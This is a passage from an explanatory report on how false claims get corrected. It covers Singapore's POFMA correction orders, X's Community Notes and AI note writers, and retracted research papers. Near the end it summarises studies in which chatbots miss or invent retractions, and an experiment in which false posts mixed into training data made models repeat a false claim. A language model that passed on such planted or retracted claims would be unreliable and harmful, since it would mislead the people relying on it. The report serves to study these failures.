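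The government objected to three statements. The first was that Wong had not recused himself from the compulsory purchase of 38 Oxley Road, a house at the centre of a dispute in the family of a former prime minister whom Wong had once represented. The second was that Sylvia Lim, an opposition MP, was not allowed any follow-up questions in a debate on the reappointment. The third was that the constitution requires the Attorney-General to retire at 60, without exception.

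The article is still online under its notice, and the site has added a reply. The Online Citizen's *The chair was empty. The question wasn't* (2026) denies that the statements, read in context, are false statements of fact. It argues that the government relied on a 2017 recusal without producing a document showing that it still applied, and that the site's own news report had made the same claim about Lim without attracting an order. The recusal argument is stronger because a document could settle it. The complaint about uneven enforcement is fair, but it doesn't show that the claim about Lim is true.

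The notice had to appear on page two or three, which cost S$10,400, according to MustShareNews' *The Online Citizen seeks donations to pay S$10.4K POFMA correction notice*. The site asked its readers for the money and said it intended to challenge the order. The notice appeared on 26 March, the same day the site received another order with the same print requirement for a different article. If the second notice cost the same, the two together cost S$20,800, slightly more than the maximum fine for an individual who defies an order.

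In the *MDDI-MinLaw Joint Statement on Print Correction Notices under POFMA* (2026), the digital and law ministries give two reasons for using print. They argue that online falsehoods also spread by word of mouth to people who never saw the original, and they point to the site's record of 24 Correction Directions in six years. Three of these had gone to court, and the site had lost each time.

We, The Citizens' *WTC Wrap* (2026), a newsletter critical of the government, objects that the site had to pay for the notice even if it planned to contest the order, and that the government has ample means to publish its own rebuttals. It also questions whether foreign disinformation campaigns will ever pay for newspaper advertisements.

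The print notice is hard to justify as a way to reach the article's readers, because people who read an independent website may not read a printed newspaper. It makes more sense if the claim had already spread to the general public, but then the government could have bought the space itself. Making the site pay for the notice looks more like a penalty, and the site had to pay before any court had ruled on the article.

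By contrast, the site could go on publishing. In June the government made two more web addresses Declared Online Locations. One was the site's usual address without the "www". An earlier declaration had covered the address with "www", and the operator had moved most new articles to the address without it, which could still carry advertising. The new declaration doesn't require either site to close, according to MDDI's *The Online Citizen's (TOC) Alternate Website and Heidoh's Website* (2026).

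### AI-generated videos with no correction

The government has been less eager to correct some AI-generated falsehoods. Early in 2026, YouTube accounts published many AI-generated videos with invented stories about Singapore. One, dated 17 January, called Prime Minister Lawrence Wong's resignation "a foregone conclusion". An MP asked why the government had not issued a Correction Direction.

The Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI, 2026) replied that people living in Singapore would clearly see that the stories were made up. It added that YouTube had already removed most of the videos and accounts the ministry knew of, for breaking the platform's own rules on misinformation and spam. Similar videos and accounts had since appeared.

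Videos that most people recognise as fake can still mislead others. Lim later asked whether the government tests such videos on vulnerable groups before deciding that they are obvious fabrications. MDDI (2026) answered that it weighs a range of factors, acknowledged that some people are less confident at telling fact from falsehood, and pointed to public education, but it described no tests. It also confirmed that the Act covers deepfakes, and that a separate law, the Online Criminal Harms Act, allows the government to have content blocked when it suspects certain crimes.

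The case for not issuing corrections is stronger for the videos YouTube removed. Nobody was defending them, and an anonymous spammer is unlikely to publish a correction. A Targeted Correction Direction could have been issued to YouTube instead, but its extra provisions for copies cover only identical ones. Someone using AI can produce a slightly different video each time, and each might need a new order. Still, removal left the people who had believed the videos without a correction, and they would benefit most from a notice to past viewers.

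The case also shows a limit of the official figures. Correction is the norm for government orders, and the table records no orders to take down or disable a false item. But the figures don't show how often people in Singapore lose access to false material in other ways, such as when platforms remove it under their own rules or authors delete their posts.

### Do people believe the notices?

In a 2023 survey by the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) in Singapore, more than 80% of respondents said they believed the government's correction rather than the original post in each of ten real cases. RSIS's *How Effective is POFMA in Battling Online Falsehoods?* (2024) bases these results on 1,004 responses. Over half of respondents also agreed that the Act was effective in preventing falsehoods from spreading, and slightly more than a third agreed that it stopped people from creating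 them.

The result shows that respondents found the notices credible, but not that the notices changed their minds, because RSIS describes no control group. If 70% would have disbelieved a post without a notice, the notice would have changed the minds of only about 10 people in 100. People may also say in a survey that they believe an official statement when they are privately less sure.

People were less positive about the law in general. Goh cites a survey of about 2,000 people after the 2020 election, in which 39% were confident that regulations like POFMA had reduced false information online during the campaign, 20% disagreed, and the rest took neither side.

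Experiments on corrections in general suggest that the notices probably reduce belief in the false statements somewhat, and that the wording matters. The SDP's notice told readers what the government said was true. The notice on The Online Citizen's article about the Attorney-General states only that the post "contains false statements of fact" and gives a link. Readers who don't follow the link won't learn which statements are false or what is true. Psychologists advise against this kind of bare denial.

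Eugene Tan, a law professor at Singapore Management University, raises a different problem in Goh's article, which is that some people may assume a statement is probably true if the government hasn't ordered a correction. That assumption could mislead them about the AI-generated videos, for example.

### Who decides what is false?

Critics of the Act mainly object that ministers judge claims about their own government, as in the second print order. K Shanmugam, the Minister for Home Affairs, had answered questions in Parliament about two Singaporeans alleged to have served in the Israeli military. The Online Citizen published an analysis of his answers, and Shanmugam ordered a correction. One claim the order treated as false was that he had deliberately given incomplete answers.

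The Online Citizen replies in *Analytical Inference Is not a false statement of fact* (2026) that it had drawn inferences from public information and had never claimed to know what ministers privately intended. It quotes Shanmugam's assurance to Parliament in 2019 that the Act would not cover views based on accurate facts. The reply isn't conclusive, since readers can take an inference about someone's motives as a statement of fact, and the inference may be false. But readers have little means of checking the correction, because it concerns motives that the minister knows and they don't.

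Annamalai makes a similar complaint in *I Defy*, describing her posts as opinions about the legal process and the order as an abuse of power. *Singapore drop charges against rights activist ahead of UN review* (2026), a joint statement by Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and CIVICUS, called on the government to drop the charge.

The government replies that courts have the final say, and that readers can judge for themselves because the original stays up. The Court of Appeal considered both points in its 2021 ruling on appeals by the SDP and The Online Citizen. According to the summary in Singapore Courts' *Deconstructing the legal contours of POFMA*, a court reviewing a Correction Direction should ask five questions:

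1. What did the minister take the false statement to be?
2. Would an appreciable part of the audience reasonably find that statement in the publication?
3. Would a reasonable person consider it a statement of fact?
4. Is it false or misleading?
5. Has anyone in Singapore had access to it online?

Judges therefore do examine whether a statement is false, but the minister alone decides whether a correction is in the public interest. The recipient must first show a reasonable suspicion that the order fails on one of the five questions. The minister must then answer with evidence, and the court decides which side is more likely to be right. In the SDP's case, High Court judge Ang Cheng Hock had put the burden of proof on the minister, partly because ministers have much more information than the people they correct. The Court of Appeal disagreed, reasoning that courts presume officials act lawfully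 and that people could otherwise bring baseless challenges and leave the minister to do all the proving.

Ministers have a good deal of room to order corrections, because a statement that is true on one reasonable reading can still require one if it is false on another and enough readers would understand it that way. The SDP had written of "a rising proportion of Singapore PMETs getting retrenched", which the minister took to mean that the number of layoffs was rising. Professionals can make up a rising share of layoffs even while the number falls. To use invented figures, if total layoffs fall from 1,000 to 800 while layoffs of professionals fall from 500 to 480, the professionals' share rises from 50% to 60%. The court upheld the orders on this point because enough readers would have understood the sentence as a claim about numbers.

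The SDP won on a different point, over a post with a graphic showing a fall in "local" employment. The minister had counted permanent residents as locals, but the court decided that readers would take the word to mean citizens only, so the post had not made the claim that the minister corrected. The Online Citizen lost its appeal altogether. It had reported a Malaysian group's allegations about brutal execution methods in Singapore, and the court held that attributing the allegations to the group was no defence.

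Recipients seldom succeed in challenging an order. Goh reports that, up to June 2024, ministers had granted only one of 14 applications to cancel an order, after the article's author had withdrawn it and apologised. Eight of the other 13 applicants went to court. Six lost completely, one withdrew, and the SDP won in part, after which the government issued a fresh Correction Direction. Ministers may be choosing clear cases, or the test may be too easy for them to pass. We can't tell which from these figures, which also leave out people who thought an order was wrong but couldn't afford to fight it.

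The Court of Appeal also held that the orders don't restrict freedom of speech, because the recipient can leave the original up or change it, and can tell readers that the notice is in dispute. It rejected The Online Citizen's argument that freedom of speech includes a right not to speak. The court's reasoning would be harder to apply to an order to take an article down.

The Workers' Party, whose MPs all voted against the Act, wants courts to approve orders before they take effect. This would answer much of the objection to ministers acting as judges, but it would slow the orders down. The High Court took four weeks to decide the SDP's case, which would be too slow for a rumour about a disease outbreak. But reviewing an order only after it takes effect can be too slow for its recipient. During the 2020 election campaign, senior civil servants exercised the ministers' powers and issued 20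 Correction Directions. A candidate who won an appeal after polling day would still have had to display the notice during the campaign.

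## Do Community Notes reduce the harm of false posts?

Community Notes make people share false posts much less, but they usually appear after most of the sharing is over. They are short corrections that volunteers write and rate on X, formerly Twitter. X displays a note under a post if volunteers who usually disagree with each other find it helpful, whereas in Singapore a minister decides what is false.

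Community Notes began in January 2021 as Birdwatch. By June 2026, about 1.4 million people had written or rated at least one note, according to *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025), which has since been updated with newer data.

### How X chooses which notes to show

Raters call a proposed note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and X's software counts these answers as 1, 0.5 and 0. If X simply averaged them, whichever political side had more raters could attach its notes to the other side's posts. X instead uses a "bridging" algorithm, which models each rating as a sum of four terms:

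$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here $\hat{r}_{un}$ is the rating that the model predicts rater *u* will give note *n*. The other terms are:

- $\mu$, the overall mean
- $i_u$, the rater intercept, which is high for people who rate most notes generously
- $i_n$, the note intercept, which is high for notes that people like more than the other terms would predict
- $f_u f_n$, the rater's factor times the note's factor, which is positive when the note suits the rater's viewpoint and negative when it doesn't

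The software finds the numbers that best reproduce the actual ratings, without any data on who is left-wing or right-wing. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) reports that the resulting rater factor closely follows political ideology, with negative values for left-leaning rating habits and positive values for right-leaning ones. If only one side likes a note, the last term accounts for its support and the note intercept stays low. A note needs good ratings from people with different factors to get a high intercept.

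Suppose 90 left-leaning raters (factor −1) and 10 right-leaning raters (factor +1) rate two notes. In this invented example, the overall mean is 0.2 and the rater intercepts are zero.

| | Average rating, left | Average rating, right | Average of all 100 | Note factor | Note intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Note B | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.91 | −0.45 | 0.35 |

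For Note B, the model predicts ratings of 0.2 + 0.35 + 0.45 = 1.0 from the left and 0.2 + 0.35 − 0.45 = 0.1 from the right, which matches the actual ratings. Note B is much more popular than Note A, but X would show only Note A, because a note needs an intercept of at least 0.40 to be displayed. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues recalculated the scores of notes written up to June 2026 and found no displayed note below that threshold.

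The real system also pulls every intercept towards zero, so a note with few ratings can't score highly. In practice a note needs at least ten ratings, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) by Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work on the programme at SpaceXAI, the company behind X. A separate filter holds back notes whose early support comes mostly from one side.

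Both sides can agree on a note that is wrong. But in a 2024 study that Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues cite, medical professionals checked 205 notes about COVID-19 and judged 97% of them accurate.

### The effect on sharing

*Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) followed 40,078 posts from spring 2023 for which someone had proposed a note. X displayed a note on 6,757 of them. To estimate what would have happened to each of these posts without its note, the researchers built a "synthetic control", a weighted average of posts whose proposed notes were never displayed. They chose the weights so that this average closely matched the real post's views, likes, replies and reposts until the note appeared. If the two then diverged, the note was the likely cause.

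| 48 hours after the note | Change in new activity since the note | Change in all activity since the post |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | −46.1% | −11.6% |
| Likes | −44.1% | −13.3% |
| Replies | −21.9% | −6.9% |
| Views | −13.5% | −5.5% |

(The journal has since published *Correction for Slaughter et al* (2026). The figures here are those of the original article. The preprint, *Community Notes Moderate Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online*, gave slightly different ones, such as 45.7% for reposts.)

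The figures in the right-hand column are so much smaller because the notes came late. Without a note, the average post in the study would have had 2,234 reposts, and the percentages imply that about 1,670 of these came before the note. As a rough estimate from the same percentages, the average post had about 2.7 million views, and about 1 million of them, or a little over a third, came after the note.

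Early notes reduced reposts much more than late ones. Notes that appeared within 12 hours of a post reduced its total reposts by 24.9%, compared with 4.3% for notes that took between 23 and 47 hours and 0.1% for later ones. Very late notes seem to have drawn attention to old posts, which gained more views and replies than expected, though not more likes or reposts.

*Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion by another method. The researchers collected the repost histories of 237,180 posts from October 2022 to June 2024, matched posts that had a displayed note with similar posts that didn't, and compared the change in reposting. Notes reduced reposts after they appeared by 61.2% and total reposts by 14.9%. The median note appeared 18.1 hours after the post, but a typical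 noted post received half of its first 36 hours of reposts within about six hours. The researchers estimate that total reposts would have fallen by 52.3% if every note had appeared two hours after its post.

The larger figure for later reposts may reflect real improvement. Chuai and colleagues found that notes became more effective over time, and their estimates for the months that both studies cover were about 46% to 55%, close to Slaughter's.

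The effect seems to come from people's choices, because X's published recommendation algorithm doesn't penalise a post for having a note. Left-leaning and right-leaning users cut their reposting by almost the same proportion. People who had interacted with the author before responded a little less (59%, against 68% for those who hadn't), and notes also had less effect on posts from accounts with many followers. Notes may therefore have the least effect on a politician's loyal audience.

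Neither study was randomised. Raters hadn't agreed that the comparison posts needed a note, so those posts may have been less clearly false than the posts with notes, and people may have stopped sharing the falser posts for other reasons, such as many critical replies. But Slaughter and colleagues got similar results when they used only comparison posts whose notes had scored highly. X also ran a randomised test early in the programme, in which seeing a note made users 25 to 34% less likely to like or repost. This kind of test misses the effect on a user's followers, who are less likely to see a post if the user doesn't repost it, so the whole-platform estimates should be larger, as they are.

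### Authors who delete their own posts

A note can also lead the author to delete the post. Researchers can measure this effect with a regression discontinuity design, which compares posts whose notes score just above and just below the threshold for display. A note that scores 0.41 is hardly better than one that scores 0.38, but X displays only the first, so a sudden jump in deletions at the threshold is probably due to the public display.

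Chuai and colleagues found such a jump. The odds that an author deleted the post were 94.3% higher if X displayed the note. (Because this is a change in odds, the probability of deletion less than doubled. If 10% of authors would have deleted their posts without a displayed note, about 18% would have done so with one.) Account suspensions showed no similar jump, which suggests that X wasn't using the notes to decide whom to punish.

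A separate discontinuity study of 264,600 posts, by researchers at the University of Rochester and two other American universities, found that authors were 32% more likely to delete posts with public notes than posts whose notes only contributors could see. Both studies found that public notes make deletion more likely, but their estimates differ noticeably. Converting odds into probabilities explains only part of the gap unless deletion is very common even without a public note.

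Correction and deletion are therefore not strict alternatives, because a correction can lead an author to delete a post without being ordered to. This is often good for future readers, some of whom would have ignored the note. But the note disappears with the post, so people who saw the falsehood before the note appeared will find neither if they return, and the author has no obligation to tell them anything.

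### Do readers believe the notes?

There is much less evidence on whether notes change what people believe. As Slaughter and colleagues point out, a fall in reposts and likes may mean only that people are less willing to endorse a post in public.

A survey Twitter ran in the early years of the programme found that people who saw a helpful note were about 26% less likely to agree with the post. If 40 out of 100 people would have agreed without the note, about 30 would agree after reading it. This is a useful reduction, in line with the independent experiments on corrections. Unfortunately, this best-known figure on belief is also the least independent, because Twitter was testing its own product.

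Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Drolsbach and colleagues, in which people trusted generic misinformation flags less than notes that explained what was misleading about a particular post. That counts in favour of notes as a format.

A wrong note can also do harm. *Social corrections act as a double-edged sword* found in experiments in Britain, Italy and Germany that readers believed true news less when users flagged it as false. Readers may also assume that a post without a note is accurate. Eugene Tan raised the same worry about Singapore's correction orders. Slaughter and colleagues couldn't test for this.

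### Most proposed notes never appear

X displays 9.4% of the notes written since January 2024. Raters have rejected a few per cent, and the remaining 87.1% have the status "needs more ratings", which most of them will keep. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues report that the share displayed has broadly declined since May 2024.

Nobody has a good estimate of the share of false posts that get a note, because that would require a way to find all the false posts. The 90% figure for notes doesn't measure the share of false posts that X leaves uncorrected, because several notes may compete to correct one post, some notes are wrong, and some contributors write notes only to argue that a post needs no correction.

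Some notes fail because too few people rate them. A harder problem is notes that get plenty of ratings, but mostly from one side. If raters on the left or right reject every note that embarrasses a politician on their own side, those notes will fail however good the evidence is. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues cite research suggesting that the system may work badly for polarising topics, and that raters are less likely to rate notes on claims that take effort to research.

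The argument for requiring broad agreement is that it makes the notes effective, since a lower threshold would let through more notes that half the audience regards as partisan. Chuai and colleagues found that notes with higher scores reduced reposting more, which supports this argument, though a lower-scoring note might still be better than none. Because X shows its notes to everyone, requiring broad agreement seems a reasonable default for ordinary posts. It is less reasonable for a rumour during a riot, when waiting for agreement can do more harm than an occasional bad note.

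Organised groups can also exploit the need for agreement. The Columbia Journalism Review describes a note refuting a claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and methamphetamine. The note became visible within about three hours. The account behind the claim then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note as unhelpful, and about a day later the note was no longer visible. The journalists found at least twenty similar appeals by this channel and one other.

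X has made some progress on reducing delays since the 2023 study. It runs the algorithm faster, and it now automatically attaches a note to other posts that contain the same image or link, which is especially valuable because it covers copies. But new volunteers have become less likely to keep writing notes. Of those who wrote their first note in the second half of 2023, 40% were still writing a year later, compared with 31% of those who started in the second half of 2024.

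### AI note writers

In September 2025 X began to let AI systems propose notes. Anyone can build one, but it must pass automated quality checks on 50 trial notes before its notes go to raters. Its daily quota then depends on how well its notes do. X tells raters when a note is AI-generated, and only people's ratings decide which notes appear.

AI accounts soon wrote a large share of the notes. Mantzarlis (2025), in *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes*, reported that by November the most prolific contributor was an AI account with the randomly assigned name Zesty Walnut Grackle. Purnell (2026), in *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study for the R Street Institute, an American think tank, counted 27 enrolled AI accounts by March 2026, 24 of which had written at least one note. X displayed 18.0% of their notes, compared with 8.9% of human notes. Among notes that got a definite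 verdict, raters approved 88.8% of the AI notes and 68.5% of the human ones.

However, AI writers may choose easier posts, so it is fairer to compare notes on the same posts. Li and Bakker built an AI writer and ran it on X from November 2025 to January 2026. They used 108,169 ratings to compare its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts. On the scale from 0 to 1, politically neutral raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher. Left-leaning raters favoured the AI notes by nearly as much, but right-leaning raters hardly favoured them at all. Raters were more likely to praise the AI notes for good sources and less likely to call them biased.

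X nonetheless displayed a smaller share of the AI notes, 13% compared with 18%. At the time, the AI could write a note only after enough users had flagged a post, so its notes usually came later and collected fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher (0.21 versus 0.18).

The most common complaint specific to the AI notes was that they were unnecessary. Raters who were critical or lukewarm gave this reason for 37% of AI notes and 26% of human ones, on average. The AI often took jokes, satire and opinions literally. It did best on health claims and conspiracy theories, where good sources are plentiful, and had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content.

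By June 2026, X's own system, the Community Writer, was producing 52% of the notes X displayed, according to Miller and colleagues. It drafts notes with versions of Grok, X's AI model, discards those that seem unlikely to succeed, and deletes others if their early ratings are bad. This saves volunteers' time, as its notes used only 22% of all ratings. The total number of displayed notes, by people and AI, rose by 86% in the year after AI writers joined.

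Much of this seems to be additional coverage. Among posts with a displayed note in June, 42% had no human proposal and 30% had no AI proposal. Human output also held steady until at least February, by Purnell's count. AI may also reduce the delay, since a tenth of the posts in the largest feed available to AI writers arrive within nine minutes of publication. But a note drafted quickly still has to wait for raters. Miller and colleagues also measured only how many notes appeared and how often people saw them, not whether people shared or believed the posts less.

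Indicator, a publication about online deception, objects that a few bots have taken over a project meant to give ordinary users a say. It found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026, and argues that the languages and topics they cover reflect how their operators set them up. Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, replied that the growing number of AI notes shows that people "clearly value" them.

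Coleman is right that raters approve of AI notes. But the Community Writer learns from past ratings what raters will approve, which isn't quite the same as what is true. In Li and Bakker's test, raters marked AI notes as incorrect about as often as human ones, which is mildly reassuring. Expert checks of a random sample of AI notes, like the earlier check of COVID-19 notes, would be better evidence.

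AI and people can also work on the same note. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes X's Collaborative Notes, in which an experienced contributor flags a post, an AI drafts the note, and other contributors rate it and suggest changes for later versions. A displayed note is hard to change unless it proves inaccurate.

### When the false post comes from an AI account

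Grok answers users' questions in public posts on X. Contributors can propose a note on any post, so they can correct Grok's answers as they would a person's. There is little evidence on how well this works, because the large studies of sharing and deletion don't give separate results for AI accounts.

Some of the findings may not apply to AI systems. People who delete a post after a public correction are presumably embarrassed or worried about their reputation, and an automated account does not have those motives. A bigger obstacle is getting enough ratings. A false answer deep in a conversation may have only a handful of readers, too few to produce ten ratings, but one of them could still act on it, and in a private chat nobody but the user sees the answer.

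Relying on AI for notes also risks circularity. The Community Writer uses Grok models, and 2.6% of the human notes in Li and Bakker's sample cited Grok as a source. If Grok has learned something false, a note that relies on it could repeat the error, and the human raters would have to notice.

### Meta and other platforms

Meta has ended its outside fact-checking programme in the United States and introduced its own Community Notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. TikTok and YouTube have adopted similar features. Nearly all the evidence on whether these notes work still comes from X, which publishes its notes, ratings and code.

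Meta's old approach attached corrections to false posts and showed those posts to fewer people. Chuai and colleagues cite Meta's claim that this combination reduced later sharing by about 80%. They estimate that notes on X, without such demotion, reduced it by 61%. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different platforms and posts, and the 80% figure is Meta's account of its own work. Unlike a note, demotion also keeps some readers from judging a post, because they never see it.

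In April 2025 the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, recommended that Meta keep assessing how well its notes work compared with professional fact-checking, particularly when false information spreads fast enough to endanger public safety.

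## What happens to a false claim after it is retracted?

Scientists cite a paper less often once a journal has retracted it, but those who still cite it seldom mention the retraction. AI systems often don't mention it either. A retraction is like a Community Note, but it can come years after publication. By then the claim has usually spread well beyond the page that carries the retraction notice.

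### How a journal retracts a paper

Once a journal has published a retraction notice and marked the paper, databases are supposed to copy the mark. MSK Library's *Retractions, AI, and the Risks of Biomedical Misinformation* describes a case where this worked: the publisher's page had a bold red banner with a link to the notice, and PubMed, the main index of biomedical research, showed a red warning at the top of its record. By October 2026 there were 62,735 retracted papers in the database of Retraction Watch, an organisation that tracks them, according to Mohasel Arjomandi (2026), in *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?*

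A paper marked as retracted normally stays online, as recommended by the Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals. Someone who relied on the paper can then find out that it was retracted, other scientists can check whether the editors were right, and a reader who sees the result elsewhere can trace it to its source. Publishers don't always label retracted papers clearly. *An analysis of retracted papers in Computer Science* found the full text of 115 of 120 retracted papers, but only 98 had a clear label on at least one public version.

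A retracted claim isn't always false. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, reviewed the reasons given for about 12,700 retractions. Of these, 27% involved errors or unreliable results, and 22% involved fake-paper businesses or rigged peer review. But 11% involved plagiarism, and a plagiarised finding may still be sound.

### Citations after the retraction

*Continued use of retracted papers* (Hsiao and Schneider, 2022) is the largest study of how scientists cite retracted papers. It covered 7,813 retracted papers in PubMed. In open-access articles, it found 13,252 passages, mostly single sentences, that cited one of these papers after the year of its retraction. Only 722 of the passages (5.4%) acknowledged the retraction. Some of the citing articles may have been submitted before the retraction, but leaving out the retraction year should have removed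 most such cases.

Retraction does reduce citations. Mohasel Arjomandi compared 11,788 retracted papers with others from the same journals and years. Before retraction, the retracted papers received about 1.3 times as many citations as the comparison papers. That ratio fell by about half, to 0.66, in the year after retraction. A year later it was 0.47, nearly two thirds below its level before retraction.

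*Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted* reports that 238 of its 792 cited papers had more citations after retraction than before, which seems to conflict with the matched comparison. The matched comparison is better evidence. A paper retracted soon after publication has had little time to collect citations, so a before-and-after count can't show that the retraction had no effect.

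A citation that doesn't acknowledge the retraction may be only a passing mention. Gracia's study includes a check of 24 citations. None mentioned the retraction, and 15 relied on the retracted paper's results, but the sample is too small to give a reliable rate.

The claim can also be repeated without a citation to the retracted paper. Hsiao and Schneider describe a case study that followed one retracted paper through two generations of citations. Of 161 second-generation citations, 23 used information from the retracted paper without citing it directly. Readers of those 23 had no direct reference to the original, so even a perfect retraction mark on it would not have warned them.

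### The Wakefield paper

The best-known retracted paper is the 1998 article by Andrew Wakefield and colleagues in *The Lancet* that connected the MMR vaccine to autism. The journal retracted part of it in March 2004 and all of it in 2010. *Assessment of Citations of the Retracted Article by Wakefield et al* traces how long it took for later works to mention this:

| Period | Works citing the paper | Share noting a retraction |
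|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 57 | 17.5% |
| 2005–2010 | 322 | 38.2% |
| 2011–2018 | 502 | 71.7% |
| 2018 alone | 61 | 88.5% |

*A qualitative and quantitative analysis of open citations to retracted articles* (2020) found that citing authors generally acknowledged a problem before the full retraction, but the share who acknowledged it took 14 years to approach 90%.

This is far better than the usual 5%, probably because the paper is notorious. Hsiao and Schneider note that other infamous papers also have high rates. *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?* (2025) reports that retractions of highly cited papers attract more attention, and that these papers lose more citations relative to similar ones. People hear about a famous retraction from colleagues, critics and the press as well as from the retraction mark. With an obscure paper they have little but the mark to alert them, and most false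 AI answers are more like obscure papers.

### Corrections in the news

There is little good evidence on how many readers of a news story later see its correction. A newspaper can add a correction to the online article or print one in a later edition, but the printed one reaches only people who buy that edition and look at the right page. As with Singapore's notices, people who read the story on the first day may see neither correction.

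Retracted research offers indirect evidence. *Can news and social media attention reduce the influence of problematic research?* (2025) found that retracted papers with frequent news coverage gained citations after retraction, while citations to papers with no coverage did not change significantly. This gain can be consistent with the finding on highly cited papers, because a paper's citations may rise more slowly than those of similar papers. One explanation the paper offers for the gain is that many researchers never saw the retraction notice. If specialists miss the retraction of a widely reported finding, ordinary readers probably miss it more often.

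### How the mark gets lost

A PDF saved before the retraction will never gain a warning. The librarian Aaron Tay notes in *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works?* that a PDF may carry a small "Check for updates" badge that would reveal the retraction, but most readers never click it. Databases also miss some retractions. By Mohasel Arjomandi's count, PubMed flags 88.8% of the papers in its index that Retraction Watch lists as retracted. *Artificial intelligence in the retraction spotlight* adds that notices can be hard to find and may not explain what was wrong.

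Retracted papers also appear in the data that developers use to train language models. Gracia estimates that peS2o, a public collection of scientific papers for training, contains about 12,200 of them. For 79% of a checked sample, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction.

Publishing a correction as a separate document makes this kind of loss more likely. The European Union corrects errors in its laws by issuing a corrigendum, a short text giving the right wording, and leaves the original publication unchanged. Gracia looked for 2,082 of these errors in a legal training dataset and found 95.5% of them uncorrected, because the dataset contained the laws but apparently not the corrigenda. (Gracia co-founded a company that makes tools in this area, and an AI model did nearly all the reading and classification for the study.)

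### Do language models notice retractions?

Models that answer from memory mostly don't take retractions into account. In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT 4o-mini to rate the quality of 217 prominent papers, 30 times each. Journals had retracted, corrected or flagged concerns about nearly all of them, but none of the 6,510 replies mentioned these problems. The researchers also took 61 claims from retracted papers, such as "Green coffee extract reduces obesity", and asked the model whether each was true. It answered positively about two thirds of the time.

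Some of those retractions came after the model's training data ended. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, avoided this problem by using 161 prominent papers retracted well before the cut-off. Three models without web access identified only 12 to 18% of them as retracted, and often invented the reason for the retraction.

Chatbots can also wrongly flag sound papers as retracted. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a test in which 21 chatbots checked a reference list that included papers by Joachim Boldt, who has had a great many papers retracted. The chatbots identified fewer than half of the retracted papers and wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's sound ones, compared with about 4.5% of papers by other people named J. Boldt. They may have been relying on Boldt's reputation.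 Thelwall's models, which saw no author names, wrongly flagged hardly any papers.

AI tools can present retracted papers without a warning to people who are simply looking into a topic. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) put five questions about each of 15 retracted papers to nine free tools in mid-2025. The questions began with a request for a general overview of the topic and ended with whether and why the journal had retracted the paper. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five questions correctly for 8 papers. Three tools made for researchers didn't answer all five correctly for any paper. In the overviews, each tool included between 2 and 8 of the 15 papers without a warning.

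The risk is greater when a question leads directly to a retracted paper. In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025) used 93 retracted papers on stem cells to test ChatGPT-4o, asking it which study had reached a certain conclusion. The model based 74 answers on retracted papers and gave a warning in about 47.

Searching the web helps if the search finds the retraction. Tay tested AI tools on two retracted papers, one of which had received almost no attention beyond one Retraction Watch post. The "deep research" tools from OpenAI and Google, which search the open web, found both retractions, while several scholarly tools summarised the papers without a warning. But Perplexity, which also searches the web, cited 11 of 21 retracted papers without noting the retractions in a test by MIT Technology Review, reproduced on the blog beSpacific. Consensus, a research tool,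 cited 18, and the number fell to 5 after the company added retraction data.

Gracia's study includes a cleaner test of labels, in which five models saw the original and corrected wording of 59 passages of EU law and had to choose the one that applied. Without labels, they chose correctly 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. When each version had a date and was labelled as the original or the corrigendum, the four larger models chose correctly 99 to 100% of the time.

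That question was close to an instruction to look for the correction. When Tay uploaded a PDF with "RETRACTED" stamped across its pages and asked for a summary, ChatGPT and Gemini summarized it without a warning. A system therefore needs both the mark and an instruction to report it. Most of these systems are more than a year old, and newer ones may do better.

### How a false answer comes back

A false AI answer can become a source for other AI answers. Suppose a chatbot tells someone that sodium bromide is a safe substitute for table salt:

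1. The user puts the answer in an article about low-salt diets.
2. A search engine indexes the article.
3. Someone else asks a different chatbot about salt substitutes, and it retrieves the article.
4. The second chatbot repeats the claim, perhaps as something that "some sources" report.
5. Its user publishes that answer too, and there are now two pages that look like independent sources.

The pages can also end up in the training data for a later model, which could then repeat the claim without searching. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) tested this with Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. The posts said that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson, when police had charged 24 people over deliberately lit fires. Models trained on the false posts asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers about the fires, compared with 3 of 36 after training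 on corrected versions and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Most of the questions didn't mention arson. The posts made up nearly 2% of a small amount of extra training data, so one bad page among billions would have much less influence.

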